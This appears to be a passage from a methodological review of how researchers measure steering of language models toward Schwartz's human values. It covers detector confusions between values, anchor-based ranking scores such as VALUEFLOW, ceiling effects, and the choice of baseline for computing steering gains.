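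Longer definitions aren't necessarily better. The full definitions of Schwartz's values take up about 2,500 tokens, and Zhu and colleagues found that GPT models tended to pick values from the beginning and end of a list that long. In their system, a fine-tuned Llama model first labels the text five times. The system accepts the values that come up consistently and passes only the doubtful ones, on average 3.3 out of twenty, to GPT-4o. It reached an F1 of 0.69 on the 2023 arguments, compared with 0.58 when GPT-4o reasoned about every value separately.

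### Which values models confuse

Two detectors with the same accuracy can distort a score differently if they assign different wrong labels. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* measured which wrong labels 21 language models assign.

The researchers started with the texts on which ValueLlama and GPT-4.1-mini had agreed. For each of ten values, they took the 100 highest-scoring texts, limiting how many could come from one source. They then gave each model all 1,000 texts and the names of the ten values, without definitions, and asked it to rank the three values that best fit each text. One model gave so many unusable answers that the researchers left it out of the main analysis.

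For the other 20 models, the first choice matched the reference label 68.3% of the time, and one of the three choices matched it 89.2% of the time. Gemma-4-26B did best, with 85.9% of first choices correct, followed by Qwen3.6-27B with 80.6%.

About half of the wrong first choices were next to the correct value on Schwartz's circle. Randomly shuffling each model's wrong answers, while keeping its preference for certain labels, would have put only 24% next to the correct value. In 87.5% of these near misses, the correct value was the model's second or third choice. A judge that can name several values would therefore miss fewer correct ones, but it would also flag more values that aren't there.

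Some of the confusions went mostly one way:

| Correct value | Mistaken for | How often | The reverse mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |

When the values are equally common, mistakes between stimulation and hedonism largely cancel out, but the models mistook universalism for benevolence more often than the reverse, so they reported too little universalism. In the largest group of texts that at least half of the models got wrong in the same way, the models read concern for everyone as care for particular people. For example, a model might read a demand for equal access to something as a story about charity.

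The models differed a lot. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence, while Gemma-4-26B made most of the common confusions fairly rarely. Models from the same family were no more alike in their mistakes than models from different families, so a researcher can't assume that a judge will make the same mistakes as other models in its family.

These accuracy figures are probably too high for ordinary text, because the researchers chose texts that two models had found clear. The reference labels also came from models, but they are rarely plainly wrong, since the two human readers agreed on a different label for only 13 of the 1,000 texts.

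### What this does to a universalism score

Suppose a researcher steers a model towards universalism, and the number of responses that mainly express it rises from 100 to 500 out of 1,000. The judge makes mistakes at the average rate in the Russian study. It finds 47.5% of the universalism texts, and 83.3% of the texts it labels as universalism are correct. Because each value had 100 texts in that study, this precision works out to a false-positive rate of about 1.1%. The judge would count

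$$0.475 \times 100 + 0.011 \times 900 \approx 57$$

universalism responses before steering and

$$0.475 \times 500 + 0.011 \times 500 \approx 243$$

after it. The true gain is 40 percentage points, but the measured gain is about 19.

The judge would also label about 118 of the 400 new universalism responses as benevolence. If few of the responses they replaced had received that label, benevolence would seem to have risen as well. The researcher might then wrongly report that steering towards universalism is weak and that it has a large off-target effect on benevolence.

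Detector errors also distort comparisons between values. The models found 81.8% of the benevolence texts, so if steering had added 400 benevolence responses instead, the judge would have found about 327 of them, compared with 190 of the 400 universalism responses. Benevolence would look much easier to steer toward even if steering worked equally well for both values. If a prompt asked for benevolence but produced universalism, the judge would still label about 30 of every 100 such responses as benevolence.

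These rates don't apply to every detector. Abbo and Belpaeme's classifier checks for each value separately instead of choosing among ten, and its labels for everyday chats suggest that it makes the opposite error, finding universalism too readily. A researcher has to measure these confusions for the specific detector and kind of text being studied.

### Context, model size and the circle

More context, a larger model and a better grasp of Schwartz's theory might all be expected to make a detector more accurate. In *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, Yeste and Rosso tested the first two on the 2024 sentences. They also tested the effect of adding two short passages of guidance, such as a definition of a value or an explanation of how two values differ, which a program chose to suit the input. These are the macro-F1 scores:

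| Detector | Sentence alone | With the document | With document and guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-base | 0.260 | 0.285 | 0.314 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 0.242 | 0.280 | 0.294 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.198 | 0.181 | 0.202 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.215 | 0.171 | 0.194 |
| Mistral Large 123B | 0.208 | 0.202 | 0.220 |

Including the document improved results only for the trained classifiers, and even for them a little context could be worse than none. DeBERTa-v3-large's score fell to 0.207 when the input included two sentences on either side.

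Larger models weren't reliably better either. DeBERTa-v3-base (184 million parameters) did better than both DeBERTa-v3-large (435 million) and Mistral Large (123 billion). But the DeBERTa models had trained on nearly 45,000 sentences from the same dataset, while the prompted models, which date from 2024 and early 2025, had seen no labelled examples. The table is therefore poor evidence of how well a judge built on a current model would do.

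Guidance raised every model's average score by 0.013 to 0.030. To find out why, Yeste and Rosso replaced the chosen passages with random ones from the same collection. Gemma lost most or all of the benefit, so a judge of this kind needs guidance that suits the text. DeBERTa-v3-base kept nearly all of it, apparently because it had learned from the definitions of the values it saw during training.

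Guidance can also make a detector confuse a topic with a value. In one article, a minister argued that keeping up living standards requires immigration. Given the rest of the document and guidance on societal security, DeBERTa correctly labelled this sentence as societal security. Elsewhere in the article, a commissioner admitted that the authorities must handle irregular arrivals better. The annotators had labelled that sentence as conformity to rules, but with the same guidance DeBERTa added societal security. Both sentences were about migration, but the annotators found societal security only in the first.

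The circular structure has made detectors' mistakes more orderly without making them much rarer. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Beyond Independent Labels*, kept a trained DeBERTa classifier and changed only the step that turns its scores into labels. Normally each value has its own threshold. In their version, a program picks the set of values with the highest total

$$\sum_{k} u_k + \sum_{i<j} W_{ij},$$

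where both sums run over the values in the set. Here $u_k$ measures how far the score for value $k$ is above its threshold, or below it if negative. $W_{ij}$ is a small bonus for two values that are close together on the circle and a penalty for two that are opposite.

The new step changed the labels of only 2.5% of the sentences, and macro-F1 rose from 0.2934 to 0.2943, which is within the noise. But the labels fit Schwartz's circle better on a measure that Yeste and Rosso devised. This improvement almost disappeared when they shuffled the order of the values, so it depended on Schwartz's arrangement.

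In a steering study, the penalty for opposite values could be a drawback, because it could make a detector miss an off-target change on the other side of the circle. For example, the reply that suggested shopping on Sundays and working on weekdays supported both benevolence and achievement, but a detector with this penalty would be less likely to report both.

Yeste and Rosso also described the circle in their prompt to Qwen2.5-72B. The average number of values the model flagged per sentence rose from 1.07 to 1.50, while macro-F1 fell slightly, from 0.243 to 0.240. A researcher who made this change to a judge's prompt halfway through a study would find 40% more values, even if the texts had not changed.

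### From human text to model text

The classifiers above learned from text written by people, so a high score on the original test set doesn't guarantee that they will work as well on the model-written text in a steering study. Yeste and Rosso acknowledge that part of their classifiers' advantage comes from training on the same dataset they were tested on, and they leave tests on other datasets to future work.

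Assistants' responses tend to be longer than ValueNet's one-sentence descriptions, and they often give several options or hedge their advice. A classifier that has learned to recognise benevolence in "driving a friend to the hospital" may miss it in one item of a list of suggestions.

In *Measuring Human-AI Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, Norhashim and Hahn (2024) gave GPT-3.5 short stories and asked about a moral and an immoral way to act. A classifier trained on people's arguments then labelled the norms behind the stories, such as "It's kind to wait for people." People had written these norms, so the classifier didn't have to label text written by a model. The norms were still a new kind of text for the classifier, though, because they aren't full arguments. The method also can't score open-ended responses.

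If a detector has the same error rates on baseline and steered responses, its errors will usually make a gain look smaller. The problem is more serious when steering changes how easy the value is to detect. Suppose half of the responses express benevolence both before and after steering, and the detector wrongly flags 10% of the others. Before steering, the kindness is implicit in the advice, and the detector finds 60% of it. After steering, the model keeps mentioning how important kindness is, and the detector finds 80%. The measured presence rate rises from 35% to 45%, even though the true rate is still 50%.

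To reveal this, the researcher needs people to label a sample of responses from both conditions, and can then compute the detector's sensitivity and specificity separately for each. Testing the detector on old responses, or only on default ones, wouldn't reveal it.

### How far people agree

People's labels aren't a perfect standard either. The two readers in the Russian study agreed only 62.4% of the time, so a detector that matched one reader exactly would score 62.4% against the other. An accuracy of 62% can therefore be poor or about as good as a second human reader's, depending on where the reference labels come from.

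A detector can score higher when the reference labels come from more than one source. Gemma-4-26B matched the reference labels 85.9% of the time, while individual readers matched them 78.1% of the time. Two language models chose those labels, so Gemma may have scored higher because it labels text in similar ways, not because it recognises values better than people do.

However, more than half of the models' mistakes were on texts where both human readers had confirmed the reference label, so human disagreement doesn't explain most of them. The models' average accuracy on these 611 texts was 70.6%, only slightly above the 68.3% for the whole set.

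Agreement between annotators also depends on the question they are asked. Rakshit and colleagues' annotators, who judged whether each value was present, agreed more than the readers of the Russian texts, who chose the single most prominent value. A study that reports a detector's accuracy should therefore report how well people agreed when answering the same question about the same texts.

Two people with different thresholds for counting a value as present can get different presence rates from the same responses without either being wrong. They may still agree on how much steering raises the rate if each applies the same standard before and after steering. Keeping the same standard is easier if the annotators don't know which responses came from the steered model, since someone who expects more benevolence may be quicker to see it.

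## Can a score capture how strongly a text supports or opposes a value?

Suppose a model's default replies to the neighbour question all resemble "You could probably manage a shop or two, if it isn't much bother", and steering turns them all into the helping reply. The replies now support benevolence more strongly, but a yes-or-no detector finds benevolence in all of them both before and after steering, so the presence rate stays at 100%. A detector that treats opposition and silence as the same, as Abbo and Belpaeme's does, also misses a change from one to the other. A graded score could record both kinds of change if judges can assign grades consistently.

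### Direct rating

The simplest way to grade a text is to ask a judge for a number, for example from −10 (strong opposition) to 10 (strong support).

Different judges can give the same text very different scores. In an example from Kim and colleagues, five models rated "Stealing bread for my father who is going to starve" for benevolence and gave it −10, −8, 0, 7 and 10. Presumably some gave more weight to the theft and others to the care for the father.

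VALUEFLOW (Kim et al., ICML 2026) tested this on 10,000 texts for each of Schwartz's values. Several models scored the texts, first by direct rating and then by a ranking method that the next part explains.

| | Direct rating | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Mean variance between judges' scores for a text | 12.6 | 2.1 |
| Mean gap between the highest and lowest score | 7.1 | 2.8 |
| Texts on which judges disagreed about the sign | 48% | 29% |
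| Mean change in score when the prompt was reworded | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Agreement with ValueNet's human labels on the sign | 82.5% | 86.8% |
| Agreement with ValueNet on which of two texts is more supportive | 77.4% | 84.2% |

The fall in variance is less impressive than it looks, because variance depends on how widely a method spreads its scores. Halving every rating would cut the variance to a quarter, but the judges would still disagree about the same texts. Rescaling doesn't change a score's sign, and agreement on sign improved less. Even with ranking, the judges disagreed about whether a text supports or opposes the value in 29% of cases, though many of these texts probably have scores near zero, where a small difference changes the sign. The last two rows may also overstate ranking's advantage a little, because Kim and colleagues chose their comparison format partly by checking which one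 agreed best with ValueNet.

Direct ratings also tend to cluster on a few numbers. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked five open models to rate political texts from 1 to 9, for instance on how negative a campaign advert was. Llama-3.3-70B gave most adverts either a 1 or an 8. A steering study using such a judge would record many responses as unchanged and others as jumping seven points, with few changes in between.

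### Ranking against anchor texts

Even if one judge would give a text a 3 and another would give it an 8, they may still agree that it is kinder than some other text. The ranking method relies on such agreement to place a response among anchor texts whose intensities are already known.

To build the set of anchors, Kim and colleagues collected up to 10,000 short texts for each of 32 values, with supporting and opposing texts in roughly equal numbers. Five models compared the texts in pairs and chose the one that supported the value more strongly. (If one text opposed the value and the other was unrelated to it, the models were supposed to choose the unrelated one.) Each text was compared with about 30 others, chosen at random. Kim and colleagues then used a statistical model to convert these choices into a number for each text, its utility, and rescaled the utilities to run from −10 to 10.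 Seven models checked the scores. Where at least two of them flagged a score as implausible, people rated the text, and the final score was the average of their rating and the original score. In the finished database, "Rescuing people from concentration camps" scores 8.5 for benevolence, and a text about not helping an old lady up scores −7.5.

Scoring a new response takes five steps:

1. A program draws five anchors, one from each fifth of the scale.
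2. A judge, Gemma-3-27B, orders the response and the five anchors from most supportive to most opposing.
3. The program repeats this with newly drawn anchors until it has three rankings.
4. Keeping the anchors' utilities fixed, it finds the utility of the response that makes the three rankings most probable.
5. It converts that utility to a score between −10 and 10.

The fourth step uses the Plackett-Luce formula. If $\pi_j$ is the text in place $j$ of a ranking of $k$ texts, and $u$ stands for utility, the probability of the whole ranking is

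$$P(\pi) = \prod_{j=1}^{k} \frac{e^{u_{\pi_j}}}{\sum_{l=j}^{k} e^{u_{\pi_l}}}.$$

The formula treats a ranking as a series of choices. The judge picks the most supportive of all the texts, then the most supportive of those that remain, and so on. At each choice, a text's chance of winning is proportional to $e^u$. With only two texts, a response $x$ and an anchor $a$, this reduces to the Bradley-Terry model:

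$$P(x \text{ beats } a) = \frac{e^{u_x}}{e^{u_x} + e^{u_a}}$$

For example, suppose a response meets an anchor of utility 1 three times and wins twice. The most probable utility is the one that gives the response a two-thirds chance of winning, which means odds of 2 to 1:

$$\frac{e^{u_x}}{e^{1}} = 2, \qquad u_x = 1 + \ln 2 \approx 1.69$$

This is the utility before calibration. If the response had won only once, its utility would be 1 − ln 2, or 0.31, so a single verdict can change the result by about 1.4. Ranking six texts at a time gives more information because each ranking compares the response with five anchors. If the anchors have utilities of −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8, and the judge ranks the response just below the top one, the estimate is about 6.

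A response that wins every comparison has no finite utility estimate, because a higher utility always makes its record more probable. Kim and colleagues therefore cap its score at that of the strongest anchor it was compared with. They give a response that loses every comparison a score just below that of the weakest anchor.

Calibration sets the ends of the scale and its zero. For the database, Kim and colleagues standardised the utilities and then divided them by the largest absolute value. The standard deviation cancels out, which leaves

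$$\text{score}_i = 10 \times \frac{u_i - \bar{u}}{\max_j |u_j - \bar{u}|},$$

where $\bar{u}$ is the average utility of all the texts collected for that value. A score of zero therefore belongs to the average text in the collection, which may or may not be neutral. Balancing the supporting and opposing texts should keep it close to neutral, but if the opposing texts are harsher than the supporting ones are kind, a neutral text will score above zero.

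A score near zero, the middle of the scale, is also ambiguous. A reply could get one by not mentioning the neighbour, or by supporting her in one sentence and dismissing her in the next. To tell these replies apart, a researcher also needs stance labels.

### How much better is ranking?

Kim and colleagues compared ranking with plain ratings, but a researcher can get better ratings by averaging all the numbers a judge could give, weighted by the probability it assigns to each, instead of taking the most likely one. If a judge gives a probability of 0.6 to a rating of 6, 0.3 to a 7 and 0.1 to an 8, the plain rating is 6 and the weighted one is 6.5. Licht and colleagues found that pairwise comparison beat plain ratings, but that weighted ratings matched or beat pairwise comparison. Weighting helps less when a judge puts nearly all its probability on one number, as the larger of their two Llama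 models often did. It also requires access to the probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide.

Newer judges may also benefit less from comparing texts. In *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.5-Flash agreed with the order of people's ratings more often when they compared records in pairs than when they scored each one directly. The advantage ranged from almost nothing to about 4 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points in the VALUEFLOW experiment. The tasks differ, so this doesn't prove that better judges need ranking less, but the older figures may not apply to current models.

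Comparing two answers directly can make a judge less reliable than scoring each one separately. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, took pairs of answers that a judge had already chosen between and rewrote the losing answer to make it more assertive, longer or more flattering. The judges then switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of direct comparisons, but only 9% of the time when they scored the answers separately. In another test, where both answers followed the instructions equally well, judges gave identical scores to 85% to 93% of pairs when scoring separately, but declared a tie for only 2% to 7% when comparing directly.

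These experiments concern the quality of answers, and a judge of benevolence might behave differently. The VALUEFLOW method also compares the steered and default responses with anchors rather than directly with each other. If every response is longer and more polished than the anchors, both scores may rise by a similar amount, leaving the gain much the same. The gain is more likely to be distorted if steering itself makes the model more emphatic, since a judge could mistake emphasis for stronger support.

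Forced choices between similar texts are also unstable. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small GPT models scored pairs of responses almost equally, with an average gap of 0.19 or 0.36 points out of ten, but when forced to pick a winner, they often picked a different one when asked again. This would be a serious problem for a method that used one comparison per response. It matters less for a ranking built from many comparisons, because texts that win about equally often against each other end up with similar utilities. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) found that inconsistent verdicts come mostly from pairs that are close in rank, where mistakes have little effect on the overall order.

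Repetition doesn't remove a consistent bias, such as some judges' preference for whichever text comes first. *Who can we trust?* (2026) warns against putting a judge's raw probabilities into a Bradley-Terry model for this reason. Kim and colleagues swapped the order of the texts when they built the database and chose Gemma as the judge because it had the least preference for either position.

### Steering ten models

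With this method, Kim and colleagues measured how far prompts could push ten models towards or away from each of the 32 values. The 500 questions they used, such as whether to give a large sum to charity or spend it on a luxury, came from five existing datasets. In one type of prompt, they told the model that it was a person who strongly values, slightly values, slightly rejects or strongly rejects something, and then defined the value. In the other, they showed the model three texts that a user had supposedly written or agreed with, and asked it to infer the user's values and answer accordingly.

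The steering gain is the difference between two intensity scores for the same question:

$$\Delta = s_{\text{steered}} - s_{\text{default}}$$

The baseline was the model's default response to the question alone, so the gain also includes any effect of asking the model to play a person.

The models fell into three groups. Phi-4 and Claude Sonnet 4 moved least, especially when the prompt told them to reject a value. Qwen3, GPT-4.1, gpt-oss and Mistral moved moderately, and Grok-4, Gemma-3, Gemini 2.5 and GLM-4 moved most in both directions. The order was the same for prompts with user texts, but fewer scores were extreme. Kim and colleagues also tried to steer Qwen3 by changing its internal activations, but this had only a limited effect. All ten models date from 2024 and 2025, so their successors may well fall into different groups.

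Gemma-3-27B was both the judge and one of the models whose scores changed most under steering. It may recognise its own style of kindness or selfishness more easily than another model's. Kim and colleagues report that different judges gave similar scores to default responses, but such a bias would matter most for steered responses. Scoring those again with another judge would be a good check.

A small gain can also have different causes in different models. When the prompt asked for strong rejection of benevolence in the charity question, Gemini kept the money and mocked the idea of giving, Claude declined to play the role, and Phi-4 suggested splitting the money between the charity and the luxury. Claude and Phi-4 both count as weakly steerable, but Claude refused such requests unusually often for benevolence and universalism, while Phi-4 rarely refused. Researchers should therefore report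 refusals separately from the gain.

Qwen3's answer was to donate the money. Its stated reasoning was that donating would go against the interests of the people close to it, and that those people ought to suffer for its choices. The donation supports the welfare of others but the reasoning opposes it, so any single score for benevolence will misdescribe one of them.

The effect of steering also varied by value. It was easy to get models to express more hedonism but hard to get them to express less. Conformity scores changed little in either direction. In one set of results, responses steered to reject conformity still averaged 4.7, and those steered to support it averaged 7.1. The corresponding averages for benevolence were −3.3 and 6.5.

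The difficulty of steering models away from conformity may have more to do with the prompt than with the value, however. Kim and colleagues also steered conformity through its two components, following rules and not upsetting other people. Prompting the models to reject both brought the average score down to −1.7, 6.4 points lower than prompting them to reject conformity directly. They conclude that steering through components broadly matches direct steering. This holds for benevolence (−3.7 against −3.3) but not for conformity, where the models could evidently express much less of the value when the prompt described it differently.

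### High defaults

Some values had little room to rise because of a ceiling effect. The models already expressed strong support for security by default, so most of the movement Kim and colleagues measured was downwards. If a model scores 7 by default on a scale that stops at 10, it can gain at most 3, whereas a model that starts at 0 can gain 10. A rise from 7 to 9 counts for less than a rise from 0 to 4, even though the first model ends up expressing the value far more strongly.

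The ceiling can be lower than 10, because a response can't score higher than the strongest anchor it was compared with. If that anchor scored 8, the response can score at most 8, however supportive it is, and a default of 7 can rise by only one point. Including a few of the strongest anchors in every set would reduce this problem.

Ceiling effects also occur with other methods. *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier benchmark that measured personality traits and opinions, found that some models' default behaviour was already almost entirely at one end of the scale. This was true of Phi-3-mini on openness, so prompts had little room to push it further in that direction.

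The choice of questions also affects how much a score can rise. Kim and colleagues found that default responses were further from neutral when a question was closely related to the value, and close to neutral when it wasn't. The overall strength of steering was similar for both kinds of question. A study that uses only closely related questions may therefore report smaller gains for a value that models already favour.

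Dividing the gain by the available room, as with the presence scores earlier, becomes unreliable near the top of the scale. A rise from 9.5 to 9.8 uses 60% of the room, but a score can change by about 0.3 points when the judge does a few more rankings. Reporting the default and steered scores along with the gain is safer, because readers can then see whether a small gain means that steering failed or that the default score left little room to rise.

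### Steering several values at once

A user may want one response to express several values. Kim and colleagues first tested values in pairs. Values close together on Schwartz's circle combined roughly as intended, and asking for a lot of one and a little of the other shifted the balance in the right direction. When the values were opposed, one usually dominated. For example, when they prompted a model to strongly reject both conformity and hedonism, one score fell sharply, while the other fell much less or even rose slightly.

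This fits Schwartz's point that a single act can serve one value while going against another. For example, someone who turns down a party out of dislike for pleasure may be doing what their strict family expects. The 500 questions often ask for a single decision, and the prompts limit answers to 100 words, so models had little room to reject each value through a different act.

The five-value prompt strongly supported one value, slightly supported two, slightly rejected one and strongly rejected one. The strongly supported value largely determined the result. Rejected values mostly moved towards neutral instead of becoming negative, and some slightly supported values also fell. For example, conformity could fall when universalism was the main target.

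Judge error may explain some of this. When a prompt asked for strong universalism and strong rejection of benevolence, the responses usually scored as supporting universalism and near neutral on benevolence. The Russian study found that judges often mistake universalism for benevolence, so a response that expresses concern for humanity but not for friends and family could get too high a score for benevolence. The published averages can't separate that error from a real failure to follow the prompt, but human ratings of a few dozen of these responses might.

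### Agreement with people

Twenty-five people provided 2,000 ratings and 1,500 comparative judgments to check the method. The database scores differed from people's ratings by an average of 1.4 points on a scale spanning 20 points. Direct ratings by four models were off by 2.1 to 4.2 points, and the database score was closer to the human rating than the model's rating in 60% to 79% of cases.

When people chose which of two texts expressed a value better, the scores agreed with them 85.3% of the time. The average difference between the two scores was 6.44 where they agreed and 2.80 where they didn't, so most of the disagreements concerned texts of similar intensity. (The paper's commentary swaps these two figures, but its table and its conclusion fit this reading.)

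In a third test, people sorted texts into six levels of intensity. The method chose the same level 60.8% of the time and came within one level 86.7% of the time. The paper reports an average error of 0.46 levels, but this can't be right if it means the average distance. About 26% of the texts were one level off and 13% were at least two levels off, so the average distance must be at least 0.52.

All of this supports ranking over plain ratings, but the first two tests covered the short texts in the database, such as the five-word "Rescuing people from concentration camps." A steered response may be a hundred words long and include reasons and reservations, so a method that ranks the short texts well could do worse on the long ones. Kim and colleagues don't report how often two people agreed, so it's hard to say how much better than 85.3% a method could do.

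### Comparing values, and the cost

A response that scores 6 for both benevolence and security may support one more strongly than the other, because each value has its own scale, whose length depends on the most extreme text in that value's collection. Suppose the most extreme benevolence text is 5 units of utility from the average, and the most extreme security text is only 2.5 units away. A rise of one unit then adds 2 points to a benevolence score and 4 points to a security score. The same underlying change would make security seem twice as easy to steer.

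Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they don't have a single scale for all values. That makes some of their comparisons between values uncertain, including the finding that conformity moves less than other values. Comparisons between models or between two prompts are safer when they concern the same value, because the outputs are measured against the same anchors.

Ranking also takes more computation than direct rating. If Kim and colleagues scored every combination of model, value, question, prompt type and strength, they needed 1.28 million steered scores. At three rankings per score, that is 3.84 million calls to the judge, not counting the default responses, and each call includes five anchors as well as the response. Direct rating would need 1.28 million shorter calls. Weighted ratings take no more computation than plain ones, so a researcher who can see the judge's probabilities should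 probably try weighted ratings first, and check both weighted rating and ranking on a small sample that people have ranked.

Building the anchors also takes a lot of work, though others can reuse them for non-commercial research. Comparing every possible pair among 10,000 texts would take about 50 million comparisons. Using thirty comparisons per text reduces this to 300,000 for each value. Anyone who wants to measure a value outside the 32 has to build a new set of anchors. Kim and colleagues did this for several Buddhist values, such as mindfulness and non-attachment, after extracting the values from online discussions.

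## What should a response be compared with?

Suppose a researcher prompts a model to express benevolence, and 70% of its responses do. That is a good result if only 20% of them would have done so otherwise, and a poor one if 65% would have. But "otherwise" can mean several things, and each possible baseline answers a different question. (A system prompt, in the table below, is the set of instructions a model gets before the conversation starts.)

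| Baseline | What the comparison shows | What else can cause a difference |
|---|---|---|
| The input text | Whether the response adds a value that the conversation lacked | The model's ordinary habits |
| A generic prompt | Whether asking for the value adds anything to asking for a response | Any effect of mentioning values at all |
| An empty system prompt | How far steering moves the model from its default | Changes of role, length or tone that come with the steering prompt |
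| An instruction for the opposite value | How far apart two instructions can push the responses | The opposite instruction, which may do most of the pushing |
| An instruction for an unrelated value | Whether it matters which value the prompt names | Overlap between the two values |
| The same model before training | What the training changed | Everything else the model learned |

### The input and the generic prompt

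The gain count uses the input as its baseline. In the case study by Abbo and Belpaeme, 627 of the 1,000 dialogues lacked benevolence, and 418 of these gained it under the value prompt. That count overstates the value prompt's effect, because a generic prompt that asked only for a short response produced 261 gains from the same 627 dialogues. The detector's false positives add to the gains under both prompts.

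The excess gain subtracts one rate from the other:

$$\frac{418}{627} - \frac{261}{627} = 66.7\% - 41.6\% \approx 25 \text{ points}$$

(The exact difference is 157 of 627, or 25.0 points; the rounded rates give 25.1.) The value prompt therefore added 157 gains, well under half of the 418.

The correction also changes which values look easy to steer. Security had the most gains (566), but the generic prompt already produced 279 of them. Its excess gain is 42 points, fourth behind self-direction (54), achievement (53) and hedonism (49).

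An excess gain is the number of dialogues that gained benevolence only under the value prompt, minus the number that gained it only under the generic prompt. From the published counts, the first number could be anywhere from 157 to 366. Publishing both labels for each dialogue would give the exact number and help with the significance tests covered in a later section.

The input is still the right baseline for some purposes. Someone who runs a support line may only want to know how often the replies bring kindness into conversations that lack it, whatever the reason. The 66.7% measures that, but it doesn't show that the prompt caused the kindness.

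### An empty system prompt

When the baseline is the model's default response, as it was for Kim and colleagues, the gain includes every effect of the steering prompt, not just the effect of naming a value.

*Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* includes an example in which researchers asked Llama-3-8B whether it often starts arguments with people. With no system prompt, it replied that it was an AI assistant and had no personal interactions. When the system prompt told it to abide by a principle about enjoying helping others, it said that it tries to avoid conflict. With a principle about ignoring other people's needs, it said that it loves getting into debates. Both steering prompts made the model answer as if it were a person, so some of the difference from the default response comes from that role rather than from the value. A system prompt with an unrelated principle,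 such as enjoying crosswords, would be a better baseline here.

The same benchmark has an index of steerability for comparing models whose defaults differ. The researchers listed one or more such principles in the system prompt and asked yes-or-no questions about whether the model would say certain things. The index for steering in the positive direction is

$$\gamma^{+} = \frac{W(p, \hat{p}^{+}) - W(p_k, \hat{p}^{+})}{W(\hat{p}^{+}, \hat{p}^{-})}.$$

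Here $p$ is the distribution of the model's default scores and $p_k$ is the distribution after $k$ steering statements. The extremes, $\hat{p}^{+}$ and $\hat{p}^{-}$, are the distributions the model would have if it gave every answer in the positive or the negative direction. $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. The numerator is how much closer steering brought the model to the positive extreme.

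The paper describes the index as the shift relative to the model's steering capacity, which is the distance from its default to the extreme. But the formula divides by the distance between the two extremes, which doesn't depend on the default. If we simplify each distribution to the share of answers in the positive direction, the extremes are 1 and 0, and the index becomes

$$\gamma^{+} = \frac{(1 - p) - (1 - p_k)}{1} = p_k - p,$$

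which is just the plain steering gain. A model that goes from 0.9 to 1 scores 0.1, while one that goes from 0.3 to 0.5 scores 0.2, even though the first model went as far as it could. Dividing by the capacity would give 1 and 0.29.

The index therefore doesn't correct for ceiling effects, which matters for the paper's finding that models are usually easier to steer in the negative direction. A single statement moved Llama-3-8B by an average of 0.22 in the positive direction and 0.56 in the negative. The model may resist positive steering, or its default answers may already have been mostly positive, leaving more room to move down than up.

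### An instruction for the opposite value

Conflict-driven Value Probing, the method of Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, compares a model's responses to a neutral prompt with its responses when given roles on both sides of a conflict. They took 12 pairs of opposed values from Schwartz's circle, such as achievement and benevolence, and wrote three scenarios for each pair. In one, an athlete about to break a record sees a rival collapse and would lose the record by stopping to help. GPT-4o turned the scenarios into 1,440 questions, including tests of pressure and framing.

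The neutral prompt asks what the person should do and why. When the target is benevolence, the supporting role is a sportsman who puts compassion before victory, and the opposing role is an athlete who cares about legacy and records. The opposing role argues for the competing value, but not necessarily against the target.

GPT-4o also rated, from 1 to 6, how much the writer of each answer resembled someone who holds the value as a guiding principle. To validate these ratings, three students rated 150 responses. The judge's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.75 on average, and the students' ratings correlated with each other at 0.76, so the judge agreed with the students about as well as they agreed with each other. The judge's ratings also correlated at 0.87 with the models' ratings of themselves on a questionnaire. This is weaker evidence, because the models wrote their own rating at the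 top of each answer, and if the judge saw the whole answer, it could have copied that rating.

The scores fell strictly in the expected order (supporting, neutral, opposing) in 93 of the 100 combinations, compared with about 17 if the roles had no effect. Of the other seven, three were small reversals and four were ties. Four of the seven concerned universalism.

The count shows the direction of the effect but not its size. For GPT-5.6 Sol on power, the neutral score was −1.95 and the opposing score −1.98, and this counts as strictly ordered. Averaging the published scores over the ten models gives a better idea of size:

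| Value | Opposing role | Neutral prompt | Supporting role | Supporting minus neutral | Supporting minus opposing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | −1.86 | −1.69 | 1.34 | 3.03 | 3.20 |
| Benevolence | −0.59 | 2.07 | 2.29 | 0.22 | 2.88 |
| Universalism | −0.82 | 1.90 | 1.97 | 0.08 | 2.80 |
| Security | 0.72 | 1.85 | 2.30 | 0.45 | 1.58 |

The supporting role raised universalism only 0.08 above the neutral prompt, probably because the models already expressed it about as strongly as the scale allows. Nearly all of the 2.80 difference between the supporting and opposing roles therefore comes from the opposing role, and this difference makes universalism look almost as steerable as power. The 0.08 is the relevant figure for a researcher who wants more universalism from a model. Someone who wants to know whether a role can make the model abandon universalism should compare the neutral and opposing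 scores.

A score that subtracts one value from another has a similar weakness. *Model vs. User* (2026) tracks the difference between two value scores over a conversation, and notes that this difference can't show whether one value rose, the other fell, or both changed. If benevolence minus achievement goes up by 2, the model may have become kinder or just less ambitious. Reporting the two scores separately shows which one changed.

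### Mean-centring, and the questionnaire as a baseline

The scores in the table can be negative because Zhang, Xiao and colleagues mean-centred them, subtracting each model's average across its 2,880 ratings (two for each question). A benevolence rating of 5 becomes 0.5 for a model that averages 4.5, and 1.5 for one that averages 3.5. Centring removes the effect of a style that raises every value's score equally, but not of one that affects only some, such as a warm tone that makes everything sound benevolent.

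Centring does not change a steering gain within one model, because it subtracts the same average from both scores. The 93 cases would therefore be the same without it. Centring matters when researchers compare models or two kinds of test.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues made such a comparison between their conflicts and the Portrait Values Questionnaire, a standard set of 40 descriptions of people. They asked each model how well each description matched its own operating principles. After centring both sets of scores, they subtracted the average of the ten values from each value, which leaves its priority relative to the others. The shift for a value $v$ is

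$$\Delta P^{(v)} = P^{(v)}_{\text{conflict}} - P^{(v)}_{\text{questionnaire}}.$$

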